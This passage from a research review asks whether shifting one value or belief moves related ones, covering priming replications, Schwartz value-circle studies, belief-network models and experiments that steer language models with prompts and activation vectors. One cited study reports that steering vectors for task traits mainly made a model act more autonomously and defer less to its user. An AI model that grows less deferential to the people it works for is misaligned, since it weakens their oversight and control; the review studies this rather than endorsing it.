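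Other studies of this kind have a poor record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close repetitions of 49 findings in which subtle cues had seemed to change people's judgements or behaviour. Of the 18 repetitions that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations. Maio's word puzzle follows a 2001 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, in which achievement words improved people's scores. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) repeated that work with 98 people and then with 66, and found no effect either time. In the first attempt, people who had seen achievement words found slightly fewer words than the others.

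Some researchers still defend priming. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations across 43 effects of achievement primes. But that average is only as reliable as the studies behind it, and Mac Giolla and colleagues note that statistical corrections for publication bias are imperfect. The four behavioural experiments add little evidence until independent teams repeat them. This doubt applies less to the ranking experiment, because it gave students an open message about values and then asked them about values.

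### Changes over months and years

The circle also loosely describes how values change outside the laboratory. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), Bardi, Lee and colleagues surveyed four groups of people twice and calculated how much each person's score on each value had changed. They then made a two-dimensional map of the values, placing two close together if people whose scores rose on one also tended to rise on the other. If change follows the theory, the values should appear on the map in the same order as on the circle.

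| People | Time between surveys | Variation in change that the map captures | Value far out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils, mostly at schools in Germany | 9 months | 36% | None |
| 129 students in Britain | About 1 year | 36% | Achievement |
| 119 students in Britain | 3 months | 33% | Stimulation |
| 135 adults in Australia | About 2 years | 33% | Universalism (its social part) |

In all four studies, the values fell mostly in the order the theory predicts. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in the first three, but they are neighbours. Larger misplacements are harder to dismiss. Over three months, British students who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism (a correlation of −0.26), although the two values are adjacent on the theory's circle. Among the Australians, concern for equality and social justice changed together with concern for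 security, which the theory places some distance away.

A two-dimensional map would capture about a fifth of the variation even if the changes in all the values were unrelated. A third is more than that, but it leaves most of the change unexplained. Some of the remainder is measurement error, and some must be values changing independently. The changes were also small. Among the pupils, the largest average shift was a rise of 0.19 points in the importance of power, on a six-point scale.

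As with rankings, the scoring in these studies can make some values seem to fall just because others rise. In three of the four studies, people rated each value separately, but Bardi and colleagues then subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so a person's changes roughly cancel out. This is standard practice with Schwartz's questionnaires, because some people rate everything highly. The Australian survey forced a trade-off by asking people to pick the most and least important values from short lists. Like Maio, Bardi and colleagues reply that the arithmetic requires some values to fall, but doesn't explain why the opposing ones would be the ones to fall. They mention in a footnote that an analysis of the uncorrected ratings also looked promising, although it ran into errors in the three smaller samples.

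These studies fit the circle's prediction about which values change together, but they don't show that a change in one value caused a change in another. A pupil who joins a competitive sports team may come to care more about both achievement and power because the team rewards both. In the Australian sample, people who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement or a divorce, changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Events like these can affect many values at once, so they don't meet Coppock and Green's requirement that the initial change be specific.

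### The search for a replication with ratings

Asking students to rate each value separately, and analysing the ratings without any correction, would partly answer the question. A student could then rate honesty higher without changing their rating of wealth, so the scoring method would not force wealth to fall. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 articles with 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, but none of them repeats the Cardiff design with ratings.

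Most of the experiments in the review report a significant change in values, usually small to medium in size. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) describes three experiments with 142 undergraduates. Some of the students did exercises such as recalling a time when they had helped someone and writing an essay on why helping matters. Four weeks later, the effect on how much they valued the welfare of others was still 0.43 standard deviations. Spillover requires a lasting change like this in the targeted value, but the change alone is not evidence of spillover.

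Many of the experiments could not have detected the full pattern. Mikulincer and colleagues, for example, reminded students of supportive people in their lives and found that both benevolence and universalism rose. Since these values are neighbours, the result would also fit a rise in every value. Russo and colleagues name only three experiments that affected opposing values too. One is Maio's, and the other two used ratings.

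In the first of these, Döring and Hillbrink showed 82 teenagers in Germany scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, while 72 others did a puzzle. Afterwards, the viewers rated stimulation, self-direction and universalism higher than before, and conservation values lower. Relative to the puzzle group, the clearest changes were in universalism (0.40 standard deviations) and conservation (0.53). The circle predicts this pattern, but the film may have shifted all of these values directly, because its story of a young man who abandons a conventional life for the wilderness favours independence and nature over convention.

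In the second study, Bain and colleagues told 143 Australian students either that a value such as power or helpfulness is part of human nature or that it is a product of society. Students rated the value above its opposites if they had read that it was natural, and below them if they had read that it was social. This compares ratings made at a single moment, so the difference could arise because one value rose while the other did not change.

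Ye and Ng come closest to a test with uncorrected ratings. They showed 179 Chinese students pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. Western pictures raised the importance of openness and self-enhancement by 0.40 standard deviations, and Chinese pictures raised conservation and self-transcendence by 0.43. Each set of pictures raised two neighbouring groups of values together. But the study had no neutral condition, and because the pictures are primes, the general doubts about priming apply here too.

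A few results don't fit the circle well. Hirose asked Japanese students to imagine how achieving each value would feel, and all the values became more important to them. After three months, the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment and social justice, which belong to universalism, and social order, which belongs to security. In an Italian study, Russo, Döring and Barni (2023) tried to raise both self-transcendence and conservation among 140 high school students with online tasks about helping others. Only conservation rose relative to a control group. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, when following the rules was the easiest way to look after other people. If they are right, the same message can strengthen different values depending on what people take it to mean in practice.

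Russo, Danioni and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles and warn that failed experiments may have gone unpublished. The experiments give good evidence that values can change and moderate evidence that compatible values rise together. The evidence that opposing values become less important in themselves is weak, because the clearest support for it comes from rankings.

### Why values might spread where policy opinions do not

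One possible reason is that values compete in everyday life. Bardi and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. The employee has reason to comply if they value conformity and to refuse if they value self-direction. Someone who has come to care more about both will feel torn whenever this happens, and may eventually resolve the conflict by caring less about one of them. Opinions on railway subsidies and veterans' health care almost never conflict like this, so most people can hold any combination of them without ever having to choose.

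This is a hypothesis, and none of these studies measured the inner conflict it depends on. It also fits the Cardiff experiment poorly, because Bardi and colleagues expect the process to take repeated conflicts, and the students' rankings shifted within a single session. A simpler explanation for that result is that people already know what loyalty and honesty have in common, so they take praise for one as praise for the other.

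Different methods may also partly explain the contrast with policy opinions. Coppock and Green gave people arguments and let them judge each policy separately, while Maio and colleagues told people what their peers valued and had them rank the answers. If Coppock and Green had asked their readers to rank the four libertarian proposals, any proposal that rose would have pushed another down. A fair comparison would give people an argument about one value and then measure all ten values on separate scales. In 2012, Blankenship and Wegener gave people a message attacking equality in two experiments. Readers thought less favourably of equality afterwards, but the researchers measured no other value.

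## What decides how far a change spreads through a person's beliefs?

A change in one belief mostly affects the beliefs closest to it. The effect fades quickly with distance, and faster still when other beliefs hold those neighbours in place. Researchers study this with belief networks, models that represent beliefs as points joined by links. The stronger the link, the more closely two beliefs move together. These models predict how much a change in one belief will shift another, and for many pairs of policy opinions the predicted shift is so small that an ordinary survey experiment could easily miss it.

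### How a change travels along links

*Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) sets out the Causal Attitude Network model, which treats a single attitude, such as liking a politician, as a network of judgements, feelings and actions. In the paper's example, Bob judges Barack Obama to be honest and moral, comes to feel hopeful about him, and eventually puts an Obama sticker on his car. If Bob stopped believing that Obama was honest, he would probably feel less hopeful too. Feeling hopeful about a candidate can in turn make the candidate seem honest (*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, 2017). Other researchers have since applied the same idea to attitudes on different issues.

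In the model, each belief is either +1 (the person accepts it) or −1 (the person rejects it). Every pattern of beliefs has an energy, a measure of inconsistency that comes from the physics of magnets:

energy = −(sum of threshold × belief) − (sum of link strength × belief × linked belief)

A belief's threshold is the person's tendency to accept it regardless of their other beliefs. The energy falls when two positively linked beliefs agree, because their product is +1, and rises when they disagree. The probability of a pattern of beliefs is proportional to e^(−energy), so consistent patterns are more likely, but people can still hold inconsistent ones.

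Suppose a reader has three beliefs: that railway subsidies waste money, that the government wastes money in general, and that public health care wastes money. Links of 0.5 join the first belief to the second and the second to the third. All thresholds are zero, so the reader is equally likely to accept or reject each belief, and each averages 0. An article about a wasteful railway then adds 1 to the first belief's threshold. Accepting all three beliefs now has an energy of −1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2, which makes it the most likely pattern, with a probability of 47 percent. The three beliefs now average 0.76, 0.35 and 0.16.

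The first figure, 0.76, is tanh(1), where tanh is a standard function with values between −1 and 1. The other two figures also depend on the links. If the reader accepts the belief about railways, the odds of accepting the belief about government are e^0.5 to e^−0.5, or 73 to 27, which gives an average of 0.46. If the reader rejects it, the average is −0.46. Each link therefore passes on tanh(0.5), or about 46 percent, of the change in the belief before it. The belief about government moves by 0.76 × 0.46 = 0.35, and the belief about health care moves by 0.35 × 0.46 = 0.16.

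### The same correlation with less spillover

Across many readers like this one, the beliefs about railways and government correlate at 0.46 before the article appears, and the same share of a change in one belief passes to the other. The two figures match if both beliefs are measured in standard deviations, links between beliefs produce the whole correlation, and the message acts on only one of the two beliefs. But other arrangements can produce the same correlation with far less spillover. The table shows how far the same article would move each belief on average.

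| What connects the beliefs | Railways | Government | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| A shared cause and no links | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Links, plus other beliefs that stay fixed | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The shared cause could be a political party. Suppose the readers belong to two parties of equal size, and 84 percent of them hold their own party's position on each belief. The article changes some readers' views of railways but not anyone's party, so the other two beliefs don't change. Older theories of attitudes had this structure. Dalege and colleagues explain that these theories treated an attitude as a hidden cause of a person's thoughts, feelings and actions, and assumed that those thoughts, feelings and actions didn't directly influence one another.

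In the last row the links are as strong as before, but each reader's belief about government also has links of 0.5 to four beliefs that the article cannot change, such as loyalty to a party or trust in public schools. All four favour the government for half the readers and count against it for the other half. The article still persuades people about railways, but only 4 percent of the change reaches their view of government. Mark Brandt, a psychologist who has simulated such networks, described this effect in *How we connect our political beliefs*, an interview with Grossmann (2022). He said that changing one belief doesn't change everything, because beliefs "kind of hold each other in place".

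If a message acts on only one of two beliefs, the spillover to the other can therefore be anywhere from zero up to the correlation between them.

### Evidence that closer attitudes move more

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) tested whether distance in a network predicts which attitudes will change. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans. In each, they first surveyed everyone, estimated a network from the answers, and preregistered which attitudes should change and by how much. In a later survey, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of two messages. One message was about banking in both experiments, and the other was about terrorism in the first and crime in the second.

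The messages changed both the attitudes they targeted and other attitudes. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, as the distance test requires. Changes in these other attitudes also tended to accompany changes in the target attitude, as expected if the effect passes through it.

The spillover was small. Brandt told Grossmann that the other changes were "not big" and called them a secondary effect on top of an already modest persuasive effect. The network model predicts this. If a message moves its target by 0.3 standard deviations, an attitude that correlates with the target at 0.3 should move by at most 0.09 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group and no earlier survey to compare with, a shift of that size is only about twice the standard error.

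By the same arithmetic, these results are compatible with Coppock and Green's tests of four opinion articles. Opinions on those issues correlated so weakly that links could have passed on at most about 6 percent of the target effect on Mechanical Turk, none on Lucid and 22 percent in the elite sample. All three figures lie within the intervals they measured, so these tests provide little evidence about whether beliefs influence one another through links. Their experiment on religious employers is harder to explain this way because the answers correlated more strongly, if the extra words really changed anyone's opinion.

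Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's results have another possible explanation. A message about one issue may directly affect attitudes on the issues closest to it, as with nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and such direct effects would fade with distance just as spillover does. The correlation between the changes doesn't rule this out, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages, not the changes in the target attitude. The network is also an estimate for the whole sample, and Brandt doubts that correlations from a single survey show how beliefs connect within one person.

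In *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic*, Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2022) compared messages aimed at different parts of one network. They mapped the attitudes, worries and health of 6,093 Dutch people in spring 2020, then surveyed them four more times over about ten weeks. In two of these surveys, a random subset of participants first read news stories backed by invented findings. Some stories were about trust in the authorities, which had many strong links to other items (total strength 1.83). Others were about whether other people were following the rules, which had fewer or weaker links (1.02).

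The stories about trust affected trust itself, support for the COVID measures, and the belief that others comply. The stories about compliance affected only beliefs about compliance. That is what we would expect if change spreads along links, but the groups were no longer fully comparable because Chambon and colleagues analysed only participants who correctly answered a question about the story. In the control group 96 percent answered correctly, compared with 55.5 percent of those who read that compliance was high, perhaps because the news at the time mostly reported the opposite. People who remember or accept a surprising story may also differ from the rest in other ways.

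### Are central beliefs harder to change?

A belief is central if it has many or strong links to other beliefs. Dalege and colleagues expect central beliefs to resist change but to have wider effects when they do change. *Cognitive structural approach to message design* (2026) therefore recommends finding the concepts at the centre of a person's thinking and aiming messages at them, even though they may be hard to shift.

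The railway article example shows that links alone don't create resistance. The belief about government is central because it has two links and the others have one each. If an article pushed it directly with a strength of 1, it would move by 0.76, exactly as far as the belief about railways did, and both of its neighbours would move by 0.35. The neighbours offer no resistance because they are free to follow. For a reader with four fixed beliefs that all favour the government, the same push would move the central belief by only 0.20, because those beliefs can't follow.

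*Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) tested the prediction in three experiments, one with 890 American conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. The researchers used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's own moral concerns, such as presenting environmental protection to conservatives as a patriotic duty. Nine of the 12 attempts at persuasion worked. Central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones, regardless of which attitude the researchers targeted or how they measured the network.

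One objection, raised by Cassario and Brandt (2024) in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, is that Brandt and Vallabha's networks included only issues, not political identities such as being a Republican. Cassario and Brandt asked people, for many pairs of political views, how likely someone who holds one is to hold the other, and used the answers to build a separate network for each person. Across four studies, with between 387 and 1,156 participants, identities were more central than policies. Central attitudes were also more stable over time. Results were mixed on whether people with densely connected networks had more stable attitudes overall.

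A later preprint, *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change*, used both surveys and experiments. In surveys that followed 2,731 Americans, central attitudes were again more stable. In experiments with 2,195 participants, people who read a message against a central attitude had more negative thoughts and feelings about the message and rated its arguments as weaker. But the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones.

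These results are hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which links to other attitudes keep central attitudes from changing. A message may move a central attitude as easily as any other, with the attitudes linked to it then pulling it back over the following days or weeks. Or central attitudes may be stable for reasons unrelated to links. People may care more about them, talk about them more often, or hear the same arguments for them every week. In either case, a belief's central position doesn't seem to protect it from a well-chosen argument, so a message aimed at a central belief could have wide effects if the beliefs linked to it can change with it.

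### Inconsistency predicts change, but not its direction

If people try to make linked beliefs agree, those whose beliefs are most inconsistent should change them the most. Dalege and van der Does (2022) tested this in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, with 979 Americans who had some doubts about the safety of either genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Participants answered questions about 20 beliefs four times. Twelve were moral beliefs, such as whether the technology benefits children, and eight were about what others think, such as how many doctors consider it safe. Between the second and third rounds of questions, which took place in the same session, most participants read a message about the scientific evidence on safety.

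The researchers scored each belief from −1 to 1 and measured its inconsistency, which they call dissonance, as follows:

dissonance of a belief = sum over its links of (link strength × gap between the two beliefs)

In the network for modified food, for example, the strongest link was 0.30, between what people thought doctors believe and what they thought scientists believe. If someone put doctors at 0.8 and scientists at −0.2, the gap of 1 would add 0.30 to the dissonance of both beliefs.

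People with more dissonance tended to change more. The correlation between total dissonance and the size of the average change was 0.24 within the session, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between people, and 0.13 over the next ten days or so. Weighting the gaps by link strength improved the forecast a little. For changes in particular beliefs within the session, the correlation was 0.27 with this weighting and 0.20 when the researchers treated all links as equal.

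The link between dissonance and change was about as strong among people who had read no message, so the message did not produce it. Measurement error could explain part of the link. Someone who answers carelessly will give inconsistent answers the first time and different ones the second, so they will seem to have high dissonance and then to change their mind. Dissonance fell within the session, as the theory predicts, but didn't fall reliably afterwards.

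The model did not predict which way people would move. About 38 percent became more sceptical on average, even though the messages argued for safety. Among people who already viewed modified food or vaccines negatively, those with more dissonance moved further towards rejecting them, though only 43 people in the vaccine group started with negative views. As Converse saw, an inconsistency can be resolved in more than one way, and these sceptics seem to have resolved theirs by becoming more sceptical.

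### Indirect attitude change and careful thought

Psychologists study this as indirect attitude change, in which a message about one thing changes attitudes towards something else. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Persuasion*, reserve the term for cases where the target attitude changes too. But sometimes a related attitude changes more than the target, or changes when the target doesn't. Hopkins and Mummolo's argument about crime, for example, changed views on terrorism more than views on crime. In the Dutch study, stories about the pandemic's economic damage affected people's negative feelings and their worries about the COVID measures, but did not significantly change how severe they expected the economic consequences to be for themselves and their families.

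In the network model, a message that acts only on its target cannot move a related attitude further than the target, because any effect on the related attitude has to pass through the target, and links pass on at most the whole of the change. When a related attitude does move further, either the message affected it directly or its survey scale is easier to move than the target's. For instance, alarming stories about the economy could easily make someone anxious without changing their estimate of their own losses. Such cases are therefore poor evidence that one attitude changed another, although they matter to anyone who wants to know a message's side effects.

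Attention is a plausible reason the same message spreads further in some people than in others. In Keskintürk's model, people often don't make the effort to look for inconsistencies, and Dalege and van der Does expect beliefs to influence one another more when people think about them. In the railway example, doubling the strength of both links to 1 would raise the share each passes on from 46 to 76 percent. The belief about health care would then move by 0.44 instead of 0.16.

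Bustos and colleagues tested the role of careful thought in two experiments. In the first, 213 students listed either good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet, then rated the diet and, in what seemed to be a separate study, overweight people. The researchers used the number of points each student listed as a measure of how much they had thought. Ratings of the diet predicted ratings of overweight people among students who listed many points, but not among those who listed few.

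In the second experiment, 157 adults read a message for or against coffee while keeping a number in mind. Half had a three-digit number and half had an eleven-digit number. The longer number left less capacity for thinking about the message. On average, participants rated coffee 7.66 out of 9 after the favourable message and 6.62 after the unfavourable one. They then rated chocolate, and their coffee ratings predicted their chocolate ratings about twice as strongly among those with the short number (a slope of 0.68) as among those with the long one (0.33).

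Bustos and colleagues conclude that careful thought strengthens indirect change, but these slopes measure static constraint, which is how well one attitude predicts another. A more direct test is whether the message changed ratings of chocolate more among people who could think about the message. It did affect those ratings, but the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the first experiment, the instruction to list good or bad points had no significant effect on ratings of overweight people. Distraction may also have made the answers less precise, which would weaken the correlation between two ratings even if nothing had spread from one to the other. With samples this small, the experiments could have missed a real difference in spillover, so the idea remains plausible but has little direct support.

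Knaplund's doctoral dissertation, *Attitudes in memory*, compared two accounts of how changing one attitude indirectly changes another. In the first, the effect depends only on how strongly the two attitudes are associated. In the second, change spreads more easily from a general category to its members than in the opposite direction. The second account would help explain why changing a broad value might have wider effects than changing a policy opinion, since a value such as equality covers many policies. However, Knaplund's first study found no difference between the two directions. The second study found more indirect change when the relations between the objects of the attitudes came to mind more easily, which fits the idea that people must notice a connection before they act on it.

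A message can also create new links, which the calculations above leave out. In one of Brandt's experiments, people read about a farm subsidy policy they knew little about, and some learned that Democrats or Republicans supported it. Those people came to see the policy as connected to the party and, Brandt told Grossmann, to almost all the other attitudes in the study. Later changes could then spread to the policy from issues that the message never mentioned.

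## Does steering a model toward one value move the related values?

Steering a model toward one value usually moves the related values too, and on average they move as the Schwartz value circle predicts. But the match is loose, depends on how researchers steer the model, and may come partly from the data they use. The evidence covers steering through prompts and through changes to a model's internal activations.

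### Steering with a prompt

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) steered OpenAI's GPT-4o toward each of Schwartz's ten values with a one-line profile, such as "You value Power", followed by a definition of the value. The model then read real questions that people had sent to chatbots, an internet forum and an advice column. Each question came with a possible reply, and the model rated on a six-point scale how similar the reply was to its own thoughts.

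To decide which value each reply measured, the researchers had 681 people rate the replies in the same way and fill in a Schwartz questionnaire. A reply counted towards power, for example, if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's questionnaire scores for power.

Steering toward power raised the model's power score by 0.55 points and its achievement score by 0.49. Universalism fell by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86, so both changed more than power did. The table averages the results of all ten prompts by distance on the circle, counting conformity and tradition as separate steps.

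| Distance from the value in the prompt | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.47 |
| 1 step | 0.22 |
| 2 steps | 0.07 |
| 3 steps | −0.02 |
| 4 steps | −0.23 |
| 5 steps (opposite) | −0.18 |

The averages pass the direction test and, apart from a small reversal at the end, the distance test. They also pass the baseline test. Each value appears equally often at each distance, so a value that rises after every prompt could not produce this pattern.

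The results for individual prompts are less orderly. The benevolence prompt raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08, and Han, Choi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But security rose after eight of the ten prompts, by an average of 0.41 across all ten, so part of that rise is not specific to the benevolence prompt. The security prompt raised self-direction by 0.84 and security itself by only 0.56, although the two values are on opposite sides of the circle.

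Two features of the measure build in some of the human pattern, which makes a human-like result more likely. The researchers subtract the model's average rating from its scores, which forces some trade-offs between values, as in the studies of people. A reply can also count towards several values. If people who value power also tend to value achievement, many of the same replies will measure both, and a model that agrees more with those replies will score higher on both.

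Many steering studies don't check whether related values move too. For example, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a chatbot to continue 1,000 dialogues in line with a given value. An automatic classifier scored each reply only on whether it expressed that value. The average score rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83 with steering.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire hundreds of times. With plain instructions, the correlations between values did not resemble those found in people. When the models were told to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as protecting the natural environment, the correlations closely matched those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. A human-like pattern may therefore depend on giving the model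 a character to play.

Such a character can exaggerate the differences between real people. GPT-4o scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism when Han, Choi and colleagues told it that it was left-wing than when they told it that it was right-wing. In a large European survey, the gap in hedonism between left-wing and right-wing people is 0.03.

Researchers can also prompt a model for two conflicting values at once. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that one value often dominates instead of the two cancelling out. For instance, conformity dominated when the prompts combined it with hedonism. The circle does not predict this, because it represents opposing values as equally strong.

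### Two kinds of steering vector

Abootorabi and colleagues ran a much larger test with steering vectors. They built 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of 20 values, and an answer neutral about that value. For example, a question might ask whether cities should ban cars, with one answer about protecting nature and another about the cost. Most items came from a collection of arguments that people had labelled with the values each argument expresses. A language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found 89 valid.

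They then sampled 200 items per value and made vectors with seven methods. Four are difference-based, meaning they start from how the model's activations differ between the two answers. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, uses the average difference as the vector. Sparse activation steering does much the same, but first breaks the activations down into many more interpretable features. SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the average direction instead of adding a vector to them. ODESteer moves them in many small steps, recalculating the direction at each step.

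The other three methods start from the model's answers. Optimisation steering gradually adjusts a vector until the model gives the value answer a high probability and the neutral answer a low one. BiPO works similarly, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. COLD-Steer estimates how the activations would shift if the model took one small training step on the value answers.

The two approaches could have the same effect on the target value but different effects on everything else. An optimised vector only has to make the model choose the right answers, and many directions might do that, including some that may have little to do with how the model represents achievement or security. A difference-based vector is computed from the model's representations of the two answers, so it is more likely to include whatever the model associates with the value.

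### Do the vectors match the circle?

To find out, Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes anything they share, such as a general difference between human and machine writing. They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Finally, they ranked the 190 pairs by similarity and compared this ranking with the one the circle predicts, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

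The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions.

| Method | Type | Qwen base | Qwen chat | Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (activations only) | Comparison | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Optimisation steering | Optimised | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Optimised | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
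| BiPO | Optimised | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| ODESteer | Difference-based | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| SphericalSteer | Difference-based | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Difference-based | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sparse activation steering | Difference-based | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

All the correlations for difference-based vectors are statistically significant, but none for optimised vectors are. The optimised vectors match the circle less well than the unsteered model's activations do. However, the significance tests overstate how certain the results are, because they treat the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Even the best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking.

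The match generally improves with model size. With contrastive activation addition, it rises from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Google's Gemma 3 models. But the much larger and more capable Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, reaches only 0.38.

Instruction training seems to weaken the match, which falls from 0.51 to 0.33 for the best method and from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive activation addition. This matters because people mostly use chat models. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show which part of the training caused the drop.

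Abootorabi and colleagues also tried a different theory, which divides morality into six foundations in two families. One family contains care and equality, and the other contains proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Difference-based vectors were more alike within a family than across families, by 0.04 to 0.10 on the similarity scale. For optimised vectors, the gap was between −0.03 and 0.03. So the contrast between the two kinds of vector doesn't depend on Schwartz's theory, although two families are a much coarser test than a circle of 20 values.

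### Do the related values move?

Similar vectors need not have similar effects on behaviour, so the researchers tested behaviour separately. They steered each model toward one value and recorded how much more often it chose the value answer over the neutral one, on questions about every value. This gives a table of 20 rows and 20 columns, with 380 entries for the effect of steering toward one value on another. To correct for strong vectors and for values that move easily, they subtracted the row and column averages. They then combined the corrected changes into one score:

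transfer score = average over the 380 entries of (corrected change × expected relation)

The expected relation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them on the circle. Suppose that steering toward achievement produces a corrected change of 4 points in power and −3 points in benevolence as dependability. Power is close to achievement on the circle, with a cosine of 0.95, so it contributes 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 to the total. Benevolence is on the opposite side, with a cosine of −1, so it contributes −3 × −1 = 3. If its corrected change were +3 instead, it would contribute −3.

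Difference-based vectors had clearly positive transfer scores, while optimised vectors scored near zero. A second score ignores the size of the changes and measures only how steadily they decline with distance, where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. In Qwen, difference-based vectors scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and optimised ones between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, difference-based vectors scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while optimised ones scored below zero, meaning they tended to raise opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

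In Qwen, the optimised vectors were not much weaker on their own targets than the difference-based vectors. They raised the share of value answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7. In Llama, the optimised methods gained 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the four difference-based methods gained 17 to 20, so some of the contrast there may come from stronger steering. Across both models and all seven methods, the transfer score correlated at 0.84 with how well the vectors matched the circle, but also at 0.78 with the gain on the target. The Qwen results are better evidence that the kind of vector matters, because the gains on the target were closer in that model.

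Because of the correction, the scores don't show whether opposing values fell or only rose less than the averages would suggest. The rankings by British students have the same limitation. The test also covers only a narrow behaviour, choosing between two ready-made answers. With a tenth of the 200 items held out for testing, each entry in the table depends on about 20 questions, so the averages over hundreds of entries are more reliable than any single entry. Both models were base models, so the test doesn't show whether values spread in the same way in a chat model.

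### Results that do not fit the circle

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, conclude that values are linked differently in language models than in people. They asked two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, questions about 17 values, including achievement, empathy and avoidance of uncertainty. The model answered as one of 100 invented people or with no role, while the researchers amplified one of 25 internal features a hundredfold. From the answers across the 2,525 combinations of role and feature, an algorithm inferred a causal graph, in which arrows run from each value to the values it seems to influence.

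The researchers then used 25 new roles and new questions to see which values changed along with a given value. They compared their graph with a reference graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory and common sense. The table shows how often other values changed, depending on whether each graph linked them to the given value.

| Model and method | Linked in the model's own graph | Not linked | Linked in the reference graph | Not linked |
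|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

Steering one value often changed others, and even values with no link to the steered one changed about half the time. The model's own graph somewhat predicted which values would change. The reference graph did not, because the values it linked to the steered one changed less often than the rest.

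This is only weak evidence against the circle. The reference graph is GPT-4o's guess and contains no human data, and several of the 17 values, such as "anxiety disorder" and "aesthetic", have no clear place on the circle. The measure also counts a change in either direction. If the graph linked power and benevolence, a rise in benevolence after steering toward power would count as a success, although Schwartz's theory predicts a fall.

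*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five broad values from text that models wrote. Models that scored high on one of these, risk-taking, also tended to score high on self-direction and stimulation (correlations of about 0.6) and low on security (−0.78) and conformity (−0.72). This pattern fits Schwartz's circle well, but another of the five, rationality, had no strong correlation with any of Schwartz's values. These are correlations across models, so they don't show how steering one model would change its values.

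Sometimes a vector moves something other than its target. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) made vectors for five traits relevant to carrying out tasks. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. The vector for cautious handling of risk raised autonomy just as much. The baseline test should catch this kind of shared effect.

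Other vectors are more specific. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model to be more nervous and measured whether it also became more careless, because the vectors for the two traits correlated at 0.60. Carelessness rose 18 percent as much as nervousness. The correlation correctly predicted the direction of the spillover but would have been a poor guide to its size.

### Values with and without a prompt

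A prompt may also do more than bring out a value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) made two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, mainly using a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each vector is the average difference between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. For the intrinsic vector, the model answered thousands of real user questions with no instructions about values. For the prompted vector, they prompted it to prioritise the value.

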